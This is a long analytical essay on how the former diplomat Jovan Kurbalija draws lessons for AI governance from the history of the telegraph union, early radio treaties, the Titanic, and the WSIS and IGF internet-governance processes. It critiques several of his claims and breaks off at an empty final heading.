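# Jovan Kurbalija on what telegraph and internet history can teach AI governance

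## Kurbalija's work and how he reasons from history

Jovan Kurbalija is a former diplomat who has taught and written about diplomacy and digital technology for more than thirty years. He is the founding director of DiploFoundation, a training and research organisation that began in Malta, and heads the Geneva Internet Platform, a Swiss-backed centre that follows digital policy. His best-known work is a textbook on internet governance, which covers the shared rules, norms and decision procedures that shape the internet's development and use. Since the AI boom of 2023 he has applied his knowledge of history to AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and company practices that steer how people build and use AI. He argues that governments faced many of the same issues with the telegraph, radio and the internet, and that talk of AI as a wholly new technology in need of wholly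 new rules misleads them.

Kurbalija's interest in AI predates the current boom. In *History of Diplomacy and Technology*, Kurbalija (2025) recalls writing a master's thesis in Malta in 1991 on AI in diplomacy and international law. His country, Yugoslavia, was breaking up at the time, and he concluded that diplomacy outlasts states because the new states set up their own diplomatic services. In 1992 he founded a unit for information technology and diplomacy at a Maltese academy, and the unit became DiploFoundation ten years later.

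Kurbalija's textbook, *An Introduction to Internet Governance*, first came out in 2004 and has appeared in eleven languages. He launched the eighth edition in June 2025, nine years after the seventh. A friend who works in branding told him to put "AI governance" on the cover. He refused, and explained at the launch that disinformation, e-commerce and AI all reach people through TCP/IP, the internet's basic transmission protocols, so "internet" is the most specific word that still covers the field (Digital Watch, *Book launch*, 2025). That argument works for the delivery of AI to its users, but much less well for how a company trains a model or what the model can do once trained, which many people who talk about AI governance most want to govern.

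### The institutions he writes about

Kurbalija has worked inside several of the bodies he discusses. He sat on the UN's Working Group on Internet Governance in 2004 and 2005, and the annex to its final report (2005) lists him as a member. He then advised the chairman of the forum that grew out of it. In 2018 and 2019 he jointly ran the staff of the UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation as "co-Executive Director of the Secretariat", according to Digital Watch's *Jovan Kurbalija*, a biography on his own organisation's site.

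The ITU is the oldest of the institutions. Twenty European states founded it in 1865 as the International Telegraph Union to make it easier to send telegrams across borders. Today it is the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency in which governments agree on telecommunication standards and the use of radio frequencies.

The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) was a UN summit held in two parts, in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. Governments at Geneva disagreed about whether the existing arrangements for running the internet were adequate, and they asked the UN Secretary-General for a working group to prepare for Tunis. The group recommended a new space for discussion. The Tunis meeting led to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN meeting whose mandate, according to the United Nations, is to discuss the main public policy issues. It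 cannot make binding decisions.

A process is multilateral when states decide, and multistakeholder when companies, civil society and technical experts help governments shape the decision. During the first phase of WSIS, according to Drake (2016) in *The Working Group on Internet Governance*, people from outside government were sometimes barred or removed from meeting rooms, including the president of ICANN, the private body that coordinates the internet's names and addresses. The working group had twenty members from governments and twenty from elsewhere, and all of them drafted text together. Its chairman, Nitin Desai, recalls in the same volume that the engineers accepted a rough consensus that ignored extreme views, while the diplomats' rules let a single dissenter hold everything up. The group only advised, however, and the negotiation in Tunis was between governments.

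### Three layers, three revolutions, three effects

Kurbalija sets out his method in the introduction to the second edition of *History of Diplomacy and Technology*, under the label "3×3×3".

He takes the layers from Fernand Braudel, the French historian who sorted historical time by how quickly things change. The top layer is events, such as battles, treaties and conferences. Below it are eras, which last decades or centuries and have their own technologies, political structures and norms. At the bottom is what Braudel called the *longue durée*, the constants that hardly shift over centuries, such as geography and basic human impulses. Braudel warned against making too much of events, but Kurbalija wants to bring them back as "historical laboratories" in which the slower forces become visible. One of his examples is the Ems telegram of 1870, a report of a conversation between the Prussian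 king and the French ambassador. Chancellor Bismarck edited it to read as an insult and released it, and France declared war within days. Bismarck's trick was an event, but it also belongs to an electric era in which news could travel faster than people could deliberate. Kurbalija's examples of deep constants are modern submarine cables, which follow the routes of telegraph lines and ancient shipping, and the safety of the messenger, a norm he traces from the Greek herald to diplomatic immunity.

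The revolutions are writing, electricity and digitalisation. For each, Kurbalija asks what carried the messages, how states stored and protected what they knew, and how close the technology brought a diplomat to the capital and the public. He places AI within digitalisation, as the stage at which machines start to automate knowledge, rather than treating it as a fourth revolution, although he also writes that the world is now passing from an internet era into an AI era. Readers who think that a machine that can reason and act differs in kind from one that carries messages will want to challenge this choice, because much of what he later says about governing AI depends on it.

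According to Kurbalija, a new technology shifts power between states, adds new topics to negotiations and changes how diplomats do their daily work, as the telegraph did.

The first theme is power. In the nineteenth century Britain dominated the world's submarine cables, and its "All Red Line" linked the empire without relying on foreign powers. Kurbalija calls the result a near-monopoly on international communication. Germany, short of cables, turned to wireless, an effort that produced the company Telefunken. Kurbalija's account is mostly about states and empires, while Müller and Tworek, in *'The telegraph and the bank'*, trace the global network to cable entrepreneurs and the growth of modern capitalism. The two accounts are compatible, but the second complicates the first because much of Britain's power came through private firms that had their own reasons for laying cables.

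The effect on the agenda is the easiest to document. Telegraph lines stopped at national borders, so governments began negotiating common procedures and connections between their networks, which led to the union of 1865. Radio later put new issues on the agenda too.

Kurbalija has the most to say about diplomatic practice. Before the telegraph, an envoy might wait weeks or months for instructions and had to use his own judgement until they came. Afterwards the ambassador sat at "the end of the wire", waiting for instructions from the capital. The historian David Paull Nickles wrote a book about this change, *Under the Wire*, so the general point does not rest on Kurbalija alone.

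Kurbalija's most dramatic example is July 1914. In *From Telegraph (1914) to Twitter (2014)* (2014), published on CircleID, a website for the internet industry, he argues that diplomats used to a slower pace could not cope with the volume and speed of telegrams, and that this helped bring on the First World War. The time allowed for answering ultimatums shrank from the 48 hours Austria gave Serbia to the five Britain gave Germany. Kurbalija says Germany gave Russia 24 hours; it gave twelve, but the error does not undermine his point. Telegrams between the Kaiser and the Tsar crossed, so each man was answering a message the other had already followed with a newer one. Kurbalija also says the telegraph gave rulers a false sense of presence, so they stayed on holiday when in an earlier age they would have negotiated in person.

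The crossed telegrams are real, but other parts of this account are weaker. The Kaiser was back from his cruise by 27 July, before Austria declared war. Britain proposed a conference of four powers, and Germany turned it down, which it could also have done by letter. In Kurbalija's own best scene, a telegram delayed mobilisation. On the evening of 29 July, the operators in St Petersburg were ready to send out the order, but the Tsar stopped them because a conciliatory telegram had arrived from the Kaiser. The telegraph sped the crisis up and muddled it, but the claim that it prevented a settlement is much bigger, and Kurbalija himself leaves it as a counterfactual question.

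### What he thinks history is good for

"History, of course, is no oracle", Kurbalija writes in the preface to the book. He says it gives perspective, not a step-by-step guide. He repeated the point in 2025, with explicit reference to AI, in *What Can We Learn From 160 Years of Tech Diplomacy at ITU?*, published on CircleID for the ITU's anniversary.

Kurbalija recommends perspective as a remedy for what he calls "chrono-narcissism", the belief that everything important is happening now. He used the word at the textbook launch, where he said that people at a conference are excited to be part of a changing world, so they naturally suppose that this is the moment that counts. (The automatic transcript attributes the word to the moderator, but the speaker is clearly Kurbalija.) He gave two examples against this belief. One was American policy on communications technology, which he said has kept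 the same rhetoric of innovation and business interests since the United States came to the telegraph union's St Petersburg meeting. The transcript dates that meeting to 1892, but it took place in 1875, the year he gives in the anniversary essay.

The other example was the autumn of 1998. Within three months, Kurbalija said, Google and ICANN came into being, Russia brought a cybersecurity resolution to the UN, the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed not to put customs duties on electronic transmissions, and the ITU decided to hold WSIS. He traced every regime now under discussion to that period. This account is a little too tidy. WTO members agreed to the moratorium on duties in May 1998, and in September they adopted a work programme. The IGF dates from 2005, and the American law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, which Kurbalija elsewhere treats as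 one of the most consequential decisions in the field, dates from 1996. Still, several of the main forums for digital policy are more than 25 years old, and people who say a new era has begun mostly end up using them.

He puts the past to three different uses, and they need different kinds of evidence.

- **Showing continuity.** American policy and the autumn of 1998 are cases of this. The claim is that something has stayed the same, and it fails if the sameness is only in the wording, or if the counterexamples have dropped out.
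- **Offering a model.** In the anniversary essay he presents the union of 1865 as pragmatic cooperation and says that the same logic applies to AI tools, which without international agreements would run into walls at every border. Here it is not enough that the old arrangement worked. The conditions that made it work have to be present again.
- **Warning of a mistake.** July 1914 is one such case. Another is *Thirty Years of Original Sin of Digital and AI Governance*, also on CircleID, about the liability shield of 1996. A warning needs a causal story: the harm came from the thing he blames, and would not have come anyway.

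Kurbalija moves between these uses quickly, sometimes within a page. In the 1914 essay, he states that diplomatic communication has changed little in a hundred years and also argues that a change in communication helped wreck diplomacy. Both can be true, since he compares 1914 with the present in the first claim and with 1814 in the second, but a reader has to keep track of which comparison he is making.

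The main worry about Kurbalija's method is that he may find continuity because he looks for it. Three thousand years of diplomacy contain so many episodes that someone who picks a few dozen can make nearly any pattern look permanent. The deep layer makes this worse, since its purpose is to collect what does not change. If diplomacy is described as broadly as "representation and negotiation", no invention could count as having transformed it. Kurbalija also notes that people once saw the printing press, the telegraph and radio as mortal threats to statecraft, and that diplomacy survived them all. But these are only a few cases, and the survival of diplomacy is not what worries most people about AI. He also prefers gradual change by temperament. At the textbook launch he said that during his time with the UN panel he had always insisted on "evolution, not revolution", and on improving the IGF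 rather than starting again. He helped to design some of these institutions, which does not make him wrong about them, but his preference for keeping them does not come only from his study of history.

In the book, Kurbalija describes the 3×3×3 scheme as a "heuristic device" rather than a rigid formula, and the grid of revolutions and effects as an "initial research hypothesis", which he applies era by era and revisits in the conclusion. He also argues that technology and diplomacy shape each other, rejecting the idea that technology simply drives diplomacy. This is a reasonable defence of the grid as a way of asking questions. It is useful to ask of any new communication technology who gains power, what governments must now negotiate and how the work of diplomacy changes. The grid is weaker as a hypothesis, because it is hard to think of an important technology that would leave one of its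 boxes empty. To test it properly, Kurbalija would have to specify in advance what would count as a break with the past.

He does accept that AI is unusual. In a January 2026 webinar, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Predictions* (2026), he was asked whether AI's vocabulary would fade as that of blockchain and the metaverse had. He answered that the hype would have to slow down but that AI was different, "more societal", because it automates language. He also predicted that AI agents would not be the critical development of 2026, and that more chips would no longer bring better answers. Both predictions proved wrong within the year. Models kept improving sharply, and by December agents could often complete a skilled programmer's full day of work. He did not derive either prediction from the telegraph or from Braudel, so these errors do not refute his method. But he expected change to level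 off in a year when it sped up, which is the kind of error a historian of continuity has most reason to watch for.

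## The telegraph union of 1865 and the radio treaties

Kurbalija makes his fullest case for the telegraph as a model for AI in his May 2025 CircleID essay on the ITU's anniversary. In the mid-nineteenth century, he writes, clerks had to copy out and translate a telegram from Paris to Berlin at each border. Prussia and Saxony agreed to exchange messages directly, other states made regional agreements, and the union of 1865 followed. He uses this history to support his claim that AI tools would face barriers at every border without international agreements.

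The argument needs three premises:

1. A service that crosses borders works badly until governments agree on common rules for it.
2. The telegraph was such a service, and governments fixed it by treaty.
3. AI services cross borders in much the same way as telegrams did.

The history mostly bears him out. The likeness between AI services and telegrams is much less secure.

### From a shared desk in Strasbourg to a treaty in Paris

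According to the ITU's *Pre-1865 International Telegraph Agreements*, clerks at a joint station in Strasbourg recopied telegrams by hand in 1852. A French clerk wrote each telegram from Paris on a form and handed it across the table to a colleague from Baden, who translated it into German and sent it on.

Kurbalija is probably wrong that Prussia and Saxony signed the first international telegraph agreement. They did sign one in 1849, but the ITU considers the first truly international telegraph treaty to be the one between Prussia and Austria, dated 3 October 1849. It also counts fifteen Prussian agreements with other German states by the end of that decade. Under the Austrian treaty, operators from both countries met at a border station, where Austrian telegrams had priority on even dates and Prussian ones on odd dates.

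The slip doesn't weaken his argument, but he also conflates two problems, which matters more. Belgium, France and Prussia had already agreed in 1852 to let lines cross their borders without interruption. By 1865 the problem was that there were too many treaties. Depending on its route, a telegram might come under three different conventions with similar but not identical rules. The delegates in Paris replaced these with a single convention, adopted a table of prices in French francs and required the use of Morse code. A committee of mostly directors of national telegraph networks worked out the details in sixteen meetings, according to the ITU's *The 1865 International Telegraph Conference*.

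This version of the story fits AI better than Kurbalija's. Chatbot answers don't have to be recopied at borders, as telegrams once were, but AI companies do face different national rules for the same product. A single set of rules would save them trouble, as it did for people sending telegrams. The comparison also holds for interconnection, because AI services run over networks that rest on international agreements, and AI agents from different companies need a common way to exchange instructions. But companies wrote the first widely used protocols themselves, without a treaty.

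The comparison is weakest on the point Kurbalija stresses. ChatGPT reached users in most of the world within months, without a treaty on AI, because the internet was already in place. The barriers it met were deliberate. Italy's data protection authority blocked it for some weeks in 2023, and OpenAI does not offer it in China. A common technical standard would not have removed either barrier.

The incentives also differ. Joining the telegraph union benefited each member, since a state that ignored the common rules mostly hurt its own merchants. A government that restrains its own AI companies for safety's sake bears the burden at home but shares the benefit with everyone, so it may prefer to leave the restraint to others. The success of 1865 is therefore good evidence that governments can agree on technical and commercial rules for AI, but it provides very little evidence about whether they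 would agree to limit dangerous models.

### What governments kept for themselves

Kurbalija also draws the lesson that diplomacy changes slowly. He says diplomats still argue about the privacy and security of internet traffic, as their predecessors argued about telegrams at St Petersburg in 1875. The 1875 convention, translated in the ITU's *International Telegraph Convention with Berlin Revision of Service Regulations and Tariffs*, supports his comparison well.

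In the 1865 telegraph convention, governments recognised everyone's right to use the international telegraph and promised to keep messages secret. They also kept the power to stop any private telegram that seemed dangerous to the state or contrary to its laws, public order or decency. Any government could suspend the service indefinitely if it told the others at once. Officials could always write in code, but private senders could do so only between states that allowed it. A state that banned private codes still had to let coded messages pass through to other countries. Most of these issues recur in the arguments over encrypted messaging. The union connected national networks but left each government to police the messages they carried, so an AI body closely modelled on it would leave decisions about harmful uses to national governments.

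The governments accepted no liability for the telegraph service, with one exception. The Spectator reported in August 1875 that the conference had agreed, after some opposition, to let senders of special messages, the equivalent of registered letters, claim compensation if these went astray. Operators were therefore protecting themselves from claims long before the American platform law of 1996 that Kurbalija criticises. However, the governments of 1875 were worried about failures of their own service, whereas the American law concerns what users post.

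The most useful part of the 1875 convention for AI may be its structure, which Kurbalija's essay does not discuss. The delegates cut the treaty from 65 articles to 21 and moved everything likely to change into separate regulations, which technical experts could revise at regular conferences. According to the ITU, the convention then lasted until governments met to revise it in 1932. *Conférence de St-Pétersbourg* (1927), an article in the union's own journal, suggests that the delegates went a little far, because they gave some essential provisions the same status as minor details. Separating principle from detail would be even harder with AI. For example, the amount of computing power above which a model needs a safety test decides which companies the rules cover, even though it looks like a technical setting.

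Private companies were involved in the telegraph union from early on. Britain did not attend the 1865 Paris conference because companies owned its networks and the treaty needed the signatures of states. The regional unions had already admitted some companies, and at Rome in 1871–72 the members decided that companies could attend all future conferences. They could speak but not vote, according to the ITU's *International Telegraph Conference (Rome, 1871-1872)*. The members had little choice, since companies owned many of the lines, especially the undersea cables. On land, most European states ran their own telegraphs, so the officials who negotiated the rules could go home and apply them. Few governments could do that with AI today, because private companies own most of the leading models. An AI treaty would resemble the telegraph union's rules for cable companies, which governments promised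 to enforce.

### Peace congresses and war telegrams

At the signing in 1865, the French foreign minister, Édouard Drouyn de Lhuys, called the conference "a veritable Peace Congress". He said that misunderstanding often causes war and that the telegraph would help nations exchange ideas. The convention took effect on 1 January 1866. Prussia and Austria, both members, were at war by that summer, and France and Prussia went to war in 1870.

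Kurbalija does not share the minister's optimism. He lists the Ems telegram of 1870, which Bismarck edited to provoke France, among the ways the telegraph changed diplomacy. TheArticle's *How telegraphy reshaped international politics* goes further, arguing that slower communication might have saved the peace. In its scenario, the elderly king would have written Bismarck a letter, Bismarck would have travelled to Ems, and they would have worded a careful reply together. That assumes Bismarck wanted a careful reply, but he was willing to fight, and the telegraph mainly gave him a text to cut and a quick way to spread the result. In July 1914, too, the governments that faced crossed telegrams and short deadlines were already prepared to risk war. The belligerents of 1870 and most of those of 1914 belonged to the same telegraph union, but their agreement on how to connect their lines did not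 restrain how they used them.

Kurbalija supports his claim that diplomacy outlives every new technology with an anecdote in which Lord Palmerston received the first diplomatic cable in 1856 and panicked that it was "the end of diplomacy". Kurbalija gives no source, and the anecdote is best treated as a story rather than established fact. Other writers usually place the remark in the 1840s, when Palmerston was foreign secretary; in 1856 he was prime minister. The 1856 date is also odd because a working cable had linked Dover and Calais since 1851, and Britain had just used the telegraph in the Crimean War.

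### Cables, wireless and the value of a standard

Kurbalija draws his lesson about power from the rivalry between Britain's cables and Germany's wireless. He sees a parallel in the Chinese company DeepSeek, and takes its efficient models as a sign that the amount of hardware may matter less than people think.

Germany's wireless substitute for cables was a real achievement, but it still left Germany dependent on Britain during the First World War. Britain cut Germany's undersea cables within a day of declaring war in August 1914. Germany still had wireless, but anyone with a receiver could pick up its signals, and it had to send some messages over other countries' cables. One such message was the Zimmermann telegram of 1917, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. British codebreakers read it, and it helped bring America into the war. Kurbalija mentions the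 telegram in the same essay as an example of technology affecting diplomacy, but he doesn't connect it to the cables.

His claim that whoever shapes technical standards gains an economic advantage is better supported. Early radio is a good example, although he does not use it. The Marconi company's operators generally refused, outside emergencies, to exchange messages with ships that used a rival's equipment. This gave shipowners a strong reason to buy from Marconi, so the technical question of who had to answer whom was also a fight over a market. Governments set out to end the practice at the Berlin radio conference of 1906, but Britain, Italy and Japan were among six states that stayed out of a supplementary agreement on communication between ships with different systems (*International Wireless Telegraph Convention*, 1906).

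Something similar is happening at the ITU itself. The Global Network Initiative's *Tech Industry Letter on the Internet* (2025) complains that debates about AI technical standards have restarted there. *Why the Next UN Tech Election Matters*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, warns that the ITU's November 2026 conference in Doha would consider extending the agency's remit to AI. Both express concern that governments would take influence from the private and technical groups that now do much of this work.

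### The Titanic moment

Kurbalija claims that American policy has not changed since St Petersburg, with one exception. He calls this exception the Titanic moment in the Digital Watch transcript of the book launch.

Decent evidence supports the continuity. According to *The Law-Making Treaties of the International Telecommunication Union*, the American government at first declined Russia's invitation because the telegraph at home was a private business, but accepted once Russia said that company representatives would be welcome. It attended without being a member of the union. The historian Richard R. John writes in *When Techno-Diplomacy Failed* that diplomats in the 1920s argued over whether to allocate radio wavelengths by territory, which favoured state-run operators, or by type of service, which favoured technically advanced operators such as the American corporations. In November 2025,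 the American speaker at an ITU development conference, Trusty (2025), was still praising "pro-market policies".

There are other exceptions besides the Titanic. In 2023 the United States dropped its long-standing demand for free flows of data in trade talks, which the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, called a "dramatic shift". Americans were also divided over radio regulation before the Titanic sank. The navy and other departments wanted it, and American delegates helped write the Berlin convention, but the companies opposed it and the Senate sided with them.

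In the anniversary essay, Kurbalija says that after a decade of stalemate, the sinking led a reluctant United States to regulate radio "in a matter of months", but this account doesn't match the dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1906 | The United States and other powers sign the Berlin radio convention |
| 1908 | The Senate fails to ratify it |
| June 1910 | Congress requires radio on ocean-going ships with 50 or more passengers |
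| Late 1911 | Members of the Berlin convention withdraw America's invitation to their next conference, in London |
| 21 February 1912 | A Senate committee takes up the Berlin convention again |
| 3 April 1912 (reportedly) | The Senate consents to it |
| 15 April 1912 | The *Titanic* sinks |
| 5 July 1912 | Governments sign the London radio convention |
| 23 July 1912 | Congress requires two radio operators and backup power on ships |
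| 13 August 1912 | The Radio Act introduces licences for American stations and operators |
| January 1913 | The Senate consents to the London convention |

The Senate dropped its resistance to the Berlin convention about twelve days before the *Titanic* sank. The New York Herald's *President Moves to Stop Mob Rule of Wireless* (1912), printed two days after the sinking, dates the vote to "about two weeks ago". Governments had already adopted the SOS signal at Berlin in 1906, according to the ITU, and the *Titanic*'s operators used it.

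The Senate acted because every other signatory had ratified the Berlin convention by the end of 1911, and they would not let the United States help revise a treaty it had refused to join. Howeth (1963), in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*, adds that the elections of 1910 had already weakened the companies' allies in Congress. He also rejects the common view that the *Titanic* was the compelling reason for the Radio Act, because a Senate committee had finished the bill and sent it forward before the ship struck the iceberg.

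The *Titanic* disaster still had large effects. Howeth thinks it ensured that the Radio Act passed. It also sped up the rule requiring two operators, which Congress was already considering because a steamer had run aground in the Bahamas at an hour when most ships' only operator was asleep. In London, delegates added six safety rules, including a continuous radio watch on certain ships, and five of the six came from the Americans. The effect on Marconi may have been even greater. The company gave up its policy of refusing rival systems, and the New York Times' *Thirty-one Signatories Soon Will Approve Convention* (1913) links the delegates' change of mood on that question to the fresh memory of the sinking. So the disaster helped break a long resistance, though mainly that of a British company and its allies. Its clearest result was a separate treaty on safety at sea, which governments signed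 in January 1914 but which the war kept from taking full effect.

Kurbalija expects an AI crisis to work in the same way, and writes that one "is not far away". He does not say what kind of crisis he means. Digital Watch's *Why ITU's legacy still shapes our digital world* (2025) is more cautious, saying that such moments "could" force urgent agreements. That weaker claim fits the dates. A shock can speed up an agreement and make it stricter when negotiators already have a text, a scheduled meeting and a fix that everyone understands. In 1912 they had all of these, and the cause was easy to grasp. A ship less than twenty miles away had a radio, but its only operator had gone off duty after sixteen hours. AI diplomacy has meetings, including the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in 2026. Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Had a North Star* (2026) contrasts the mood there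 with the shared conviction that produced the UN in 1945. But AI diplomacy does not yet have a draft treaty with the support that the Berlin convention had by 1911. The cause of an AI disaster might also be much harder to establish, and the company involved would have strong reasons to dispute it.

The wreck of the liner *Republic* is a better warning than that of the *Titanic*. In January 1909 the *Republic* collided with another ship off Nantucket, and radio brought rescuers to about 1,650 people. The public demanded action, and Congress responded with the law of 1910, which put radios on more ships but set no rules for using them. Howeth writes that interference got worse, while newspapers lost interest and Congress felt it had done its duty. A first AI disaster could just as easily produce a quick and popular law that fails to address the problem and reduces the pressure to fix it for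 years.

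## WSIS, the IGF and multistakeholder governance

Governments wrote binding treaties for the telegraph and radio, but for the internet they mostly created forums for discussion and left the technical work to engineers and companies. Kurbalija draws on the internet experience for much of what he says about AI.

### The institutions of 1998

In the Digital Watch transcript of his book launch, Kurbalija says that the regimes he traces to the autumn of 1998 are still in place, which is true of most of them.

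| His example | When it began | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Incorporated 4 September 1998 | One of the dominant internet companies |
| ICANN | Incorporated 30 September 1998 | Still coordinates names and addresses; the US government gave up its oversight role in 2016 |
| Russia's cybersecurity resolution | Proposed in late September 1998, adopted in December | Led to decades of UN talks and, in 2025, a new UN body, the Global Mechanism |
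| WTO moratorium on customs duties | Agreed in May 1998, with a work programme in September | Renewed repeatedly; in 2024 members set it to expire by 31 March 2026 at the latest |
| ITU decision to hold WSIS | Minneapolis conference, October to November 1998 | Governments renewed the process in December 2025 |

The cybersecurity talks are the strongest evidence for Kurbalija's argument, since diplomats are still discussing the issue Russia raised in 1998. The moratorium is the weakest, because it depended on repeated short renewals for more than 25 years, and India, Indonesia and South Africa objected that it cost poorer countries revenue.

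In the January 2026 webinar transcribed by Digital Watch, Kurbalija suggested a better test of an institution than its survival: whether governance helps citizens, companies and communities with their digital problems. He described someone in Serbia who had built a business on YouTube and lost the channel. YouTube ignored the complaint, and the Serbian government could not help. Kurbalija thinks only the American and Chinese governments could have helped. Google, the company on his list, owns YouTube, and none of the other four items on the list gave anyone the power to hear the complaint.

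Kurbalija also pointed out that ICANN is a California corporation, so American authorities could in principle order it to remove a country's domain from the address system. He doubts they will, because it would hurt American interests too. Still, ICANN, one of the most durable institutions he cites, depends on one government's restraint.

### Is "internet governance" still the right name?

Kurbalija chose "internet" for his title because AI reaches people through it. He chose it from five terms, from broadest to narrowest: information and communication technology (which covers everything from carrier pigeons to AI), electric, digital, internet and AI.

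His own hopes for AI are the best counterexample. In the webinar he predicted small models that run on an organisation's servers or even on a phone, and said the key question would be whether they stay independent of any central system. Someone might download such a model over the internet, but it can then translate a letter or give bad medical advice offline. A company can also use a model internally before any customer sees it. The company's office network probably runs on TCP/IP, but that gives outsiders no say over what the model does there.

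Even when AI arrives over the internet, the protocol gives internet bodies little control over it. Banks also reach their customers online, and no one expects ICANN to supervise them. In CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, Charles Mok, a research scholar at Stanford and a veteran of internet governance, starts from much the same premise as Kurbalija but draws the opposite conclusion. He writes that most people see AI as just an application that runs on the internet, and he considers this one reason not to govern the two in the same way.

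The older term, "internet governance", has a practical advantage because governments agreed on its definition at Tunis in 2005 and reaffirmed it in 2025, while AI governance still has no agreed definition. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, who served with Kurbalija on the UN working group that proposed the Tunis definition, argues in CircleID's *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN* that the AI talks need one too. The older term therefore works well enough as the title of a textbook on digital policy, but it is little help in deciding who should inspect an AI model.

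### Knowledge and data

Kurbalija's complaint about the word "data" is more original. At the IGF in June 2025, on a panel transcribed in Digital Watch's *Main Session 2* (2025), he said the WSIS texts were about knowledge, but policy documents now mention only data. "AI is about knowledge", he added, and he hoped the twenty-year review of WSIS would reflect this.

The emphasis in UN digital policy documents has shifted from knowledge to data. The first fifty paragraphs of the World Summit on the Information Society's *Declaration of Principles* (2003), which governments adopted at Geneva, contain "knowledge" thirteen times and "data" once. The Tunis Commitment of 2005 also emphasizes knowledge, although the longer Tunis Agenda is mostly about funding and running the internet. The Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation that governments adopted in 2024, includes data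 governance as one of its five objectives. The 13 December draft of the United Nations' *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), the text of the summit's twenty-year review, uses "knowledge" five times and "data" more than twenty times.

But Kurbalija exaggerates when he says that knowledge has completely disappeared from the draft, which opens by repeating Geneva's aim that everyone should be able to create, use and share "information and knowledge". About a third of the draft's mentions of data concern statistics, such as how many people are online.

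Kurbalija's vocabulary reflects a worry about ownership. When an AI tool summarises a meeting, he says, it captures the participants' insights as well as data about them. Privacy law does little to protect those insights because it covers information about identifiable people, not good ideas with the names removed. He told the panel that his organisation had put very specific knowledge into large AI systems and found that they took and repackaged it. He gave no details of the test, so it is weak evidence.

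Kurbalija wants AI systems to credit the people and communities whose knowledge they use, including oral traditions in Africa. He also wants developers to share model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. He urges ministries, schools and companies to build their own small AI systems so that their knowledge stays with them. He said in the webinar that if he were prime minister of a small country, he would put more money into schools and local open-source platforms and not worry about lacking a national language model.

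Some of these wishes conflict. Anyone can copy openly shared weights, so a community that publishes a model trained on its traditions gives up most of its control over them. Attribution is also difficult, because training blends a vast number of texts into one set of numbers, and developers usually cannot trace a sentence in an answer to a particular author. A system that looks up documents before it answers can cite them, and small organisations can build one, so local AI is the most practical part of Kurbalija's programme.

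The Geneva declaration also gives Kurbalija less support than he suggests. The delegates mainly wanted to remove barriers to knowledge and enlarge the public domain, although they also wanted to protect public information from misappropriation. Kurbalija wants people to keep a stronger claim to what they know. On the same panel, Jhalak Kakkar, who runs a technology policy centre in New Delhi, came closer to reconciling the two positions. She said that fair use, an exception in copyright law, was meant to stop big publishers from hoarding knowledge, and that large AI companies now rely on it to train their models. She objects to who gains from openness, and her objection is compatible with the Geneva ideal.

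### Open at first, then a few firms

Kurbalija told the panel that in the internet's early days anyone could develop an online service, but eventually only a few could. He fears the same will happen with AI, and that human knowledge will end up with a handful of companies.

He also says that AI has become a commodity, citing 434 large language models in China and an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user, that his team built in under five minutes. This is compatible with his earlier point because building on a model is much easier than making one, and a five-minute agent usually depends on a model that somebody else trained. Kurbalija estimated in the webinar that his organisation had close to 500 software connections of this general kind, and called them a huge vulnerability. Similarly, anyone could publish a page on the early web, but most readers came to find pages through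 a few search engines and social networks.

His remedy is common standards that would let customers take their data and their customised systems from one AI company to another. He says people got stuck on social media platforms for lack of such standards, and that the European Union has been trying to fix this with its Digital Services Act. (The main rules on moving data and connecting rival services are in a companion law, the Digital Markets Act.)

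Such standards would help less with AI than with social media. People stay on a social network because their friends are there, but they can change chatbots without persuading anyone else to move. The high cost of training a leading model limits competition more than lock-in does, and portable data would not reduce that cost. Open models help more, because a small organisation can adapt one that a company such as DeepSeek has already paid to train. However, Kurbalija's confidence that small models will be good enough rested partly on his mistaken forecast that adding more chips would stop improving answers.

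Kakkar took a different lesson from the same history. Melinda Claybaugh of Meta had argued on the panel that existing laws cover many of the harms people fear from AI, and that governments should check whether those laws fit before regulating the technology itself. Kakkar agreed that they should check, but said that people could have made the same argument about competition law when internet platforms arrived. Competition law turned out to be badly suited to free services and to networks that become more valuable as they grow. Her example supports Kurbalija's fear better than his own account does, because it includes a mechanism and a law that governments could have changed sooner.

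### The São Paulo guidelines

Concentration also affects who gets heard. In *São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines*, Kurbalija (2024) writes that when trillion-dollar companies and marginalised communities take part in the same discussions, the result can be superficial or even manipulative. This is one reason he praises the guidelines, which governments, companies, technical experts and civil society groups adopted at the NETmundial+10 meeting in April 2024.

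The guidelines are voluntary advice for anyone who runs a policy process. The first of the thirteen deals with imbalances of power. An organiser who followed the guidelines would invite weaker groups and also help them take part. The meeting also set out practical steps, from defining an issue and finding the people it affects to drafting a text and taking comments on it.

Kurbalija thinks the guidelines overcome what he calls a false dichotomy between multilateral and multistakeholder decisions. They use a formula from Tunis, under which governments, companies and civil society each take part in their "respective" roles. But the formula mostly postpones the argument, because the parties disagree about those roles. At Geneva, governments called for "multilateral" management of the internet with everyone else fully involved, then reserved policy authority for states in the next paragraph.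 Kurbalija was more convincing at the 2025 panel, where he accepted that people sometimes have to choose between multilateral and multistakeholder decisions and asked them to choose openly.

He also wants the IGF to issue policy recommendations, as the Tunis Agenda allows. The forum has avoided this for fear that negotiation would stifle open discussion. Kurbalija suggests using AI to let participants follow what happens to their contributions, much as people track flights online. This could make drafters more honest, because a small charity would see where they dropped its proposal, but the charity would have no more power to get it restored.

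Kurbalija's best argument is about duplication. He counts more than 1,000 initiatives and proposals on AI and ethics, far more than a small country can follow, and says that anyone who proposes a new body should first show what function it would perform. The problem persists. In *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), a review for DENIC, which runs Germany's internet domain, Kleinwächter lists seven platforms for discussing AI, including a papal encyclical, that have little connection with one another.

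### A permanent forum

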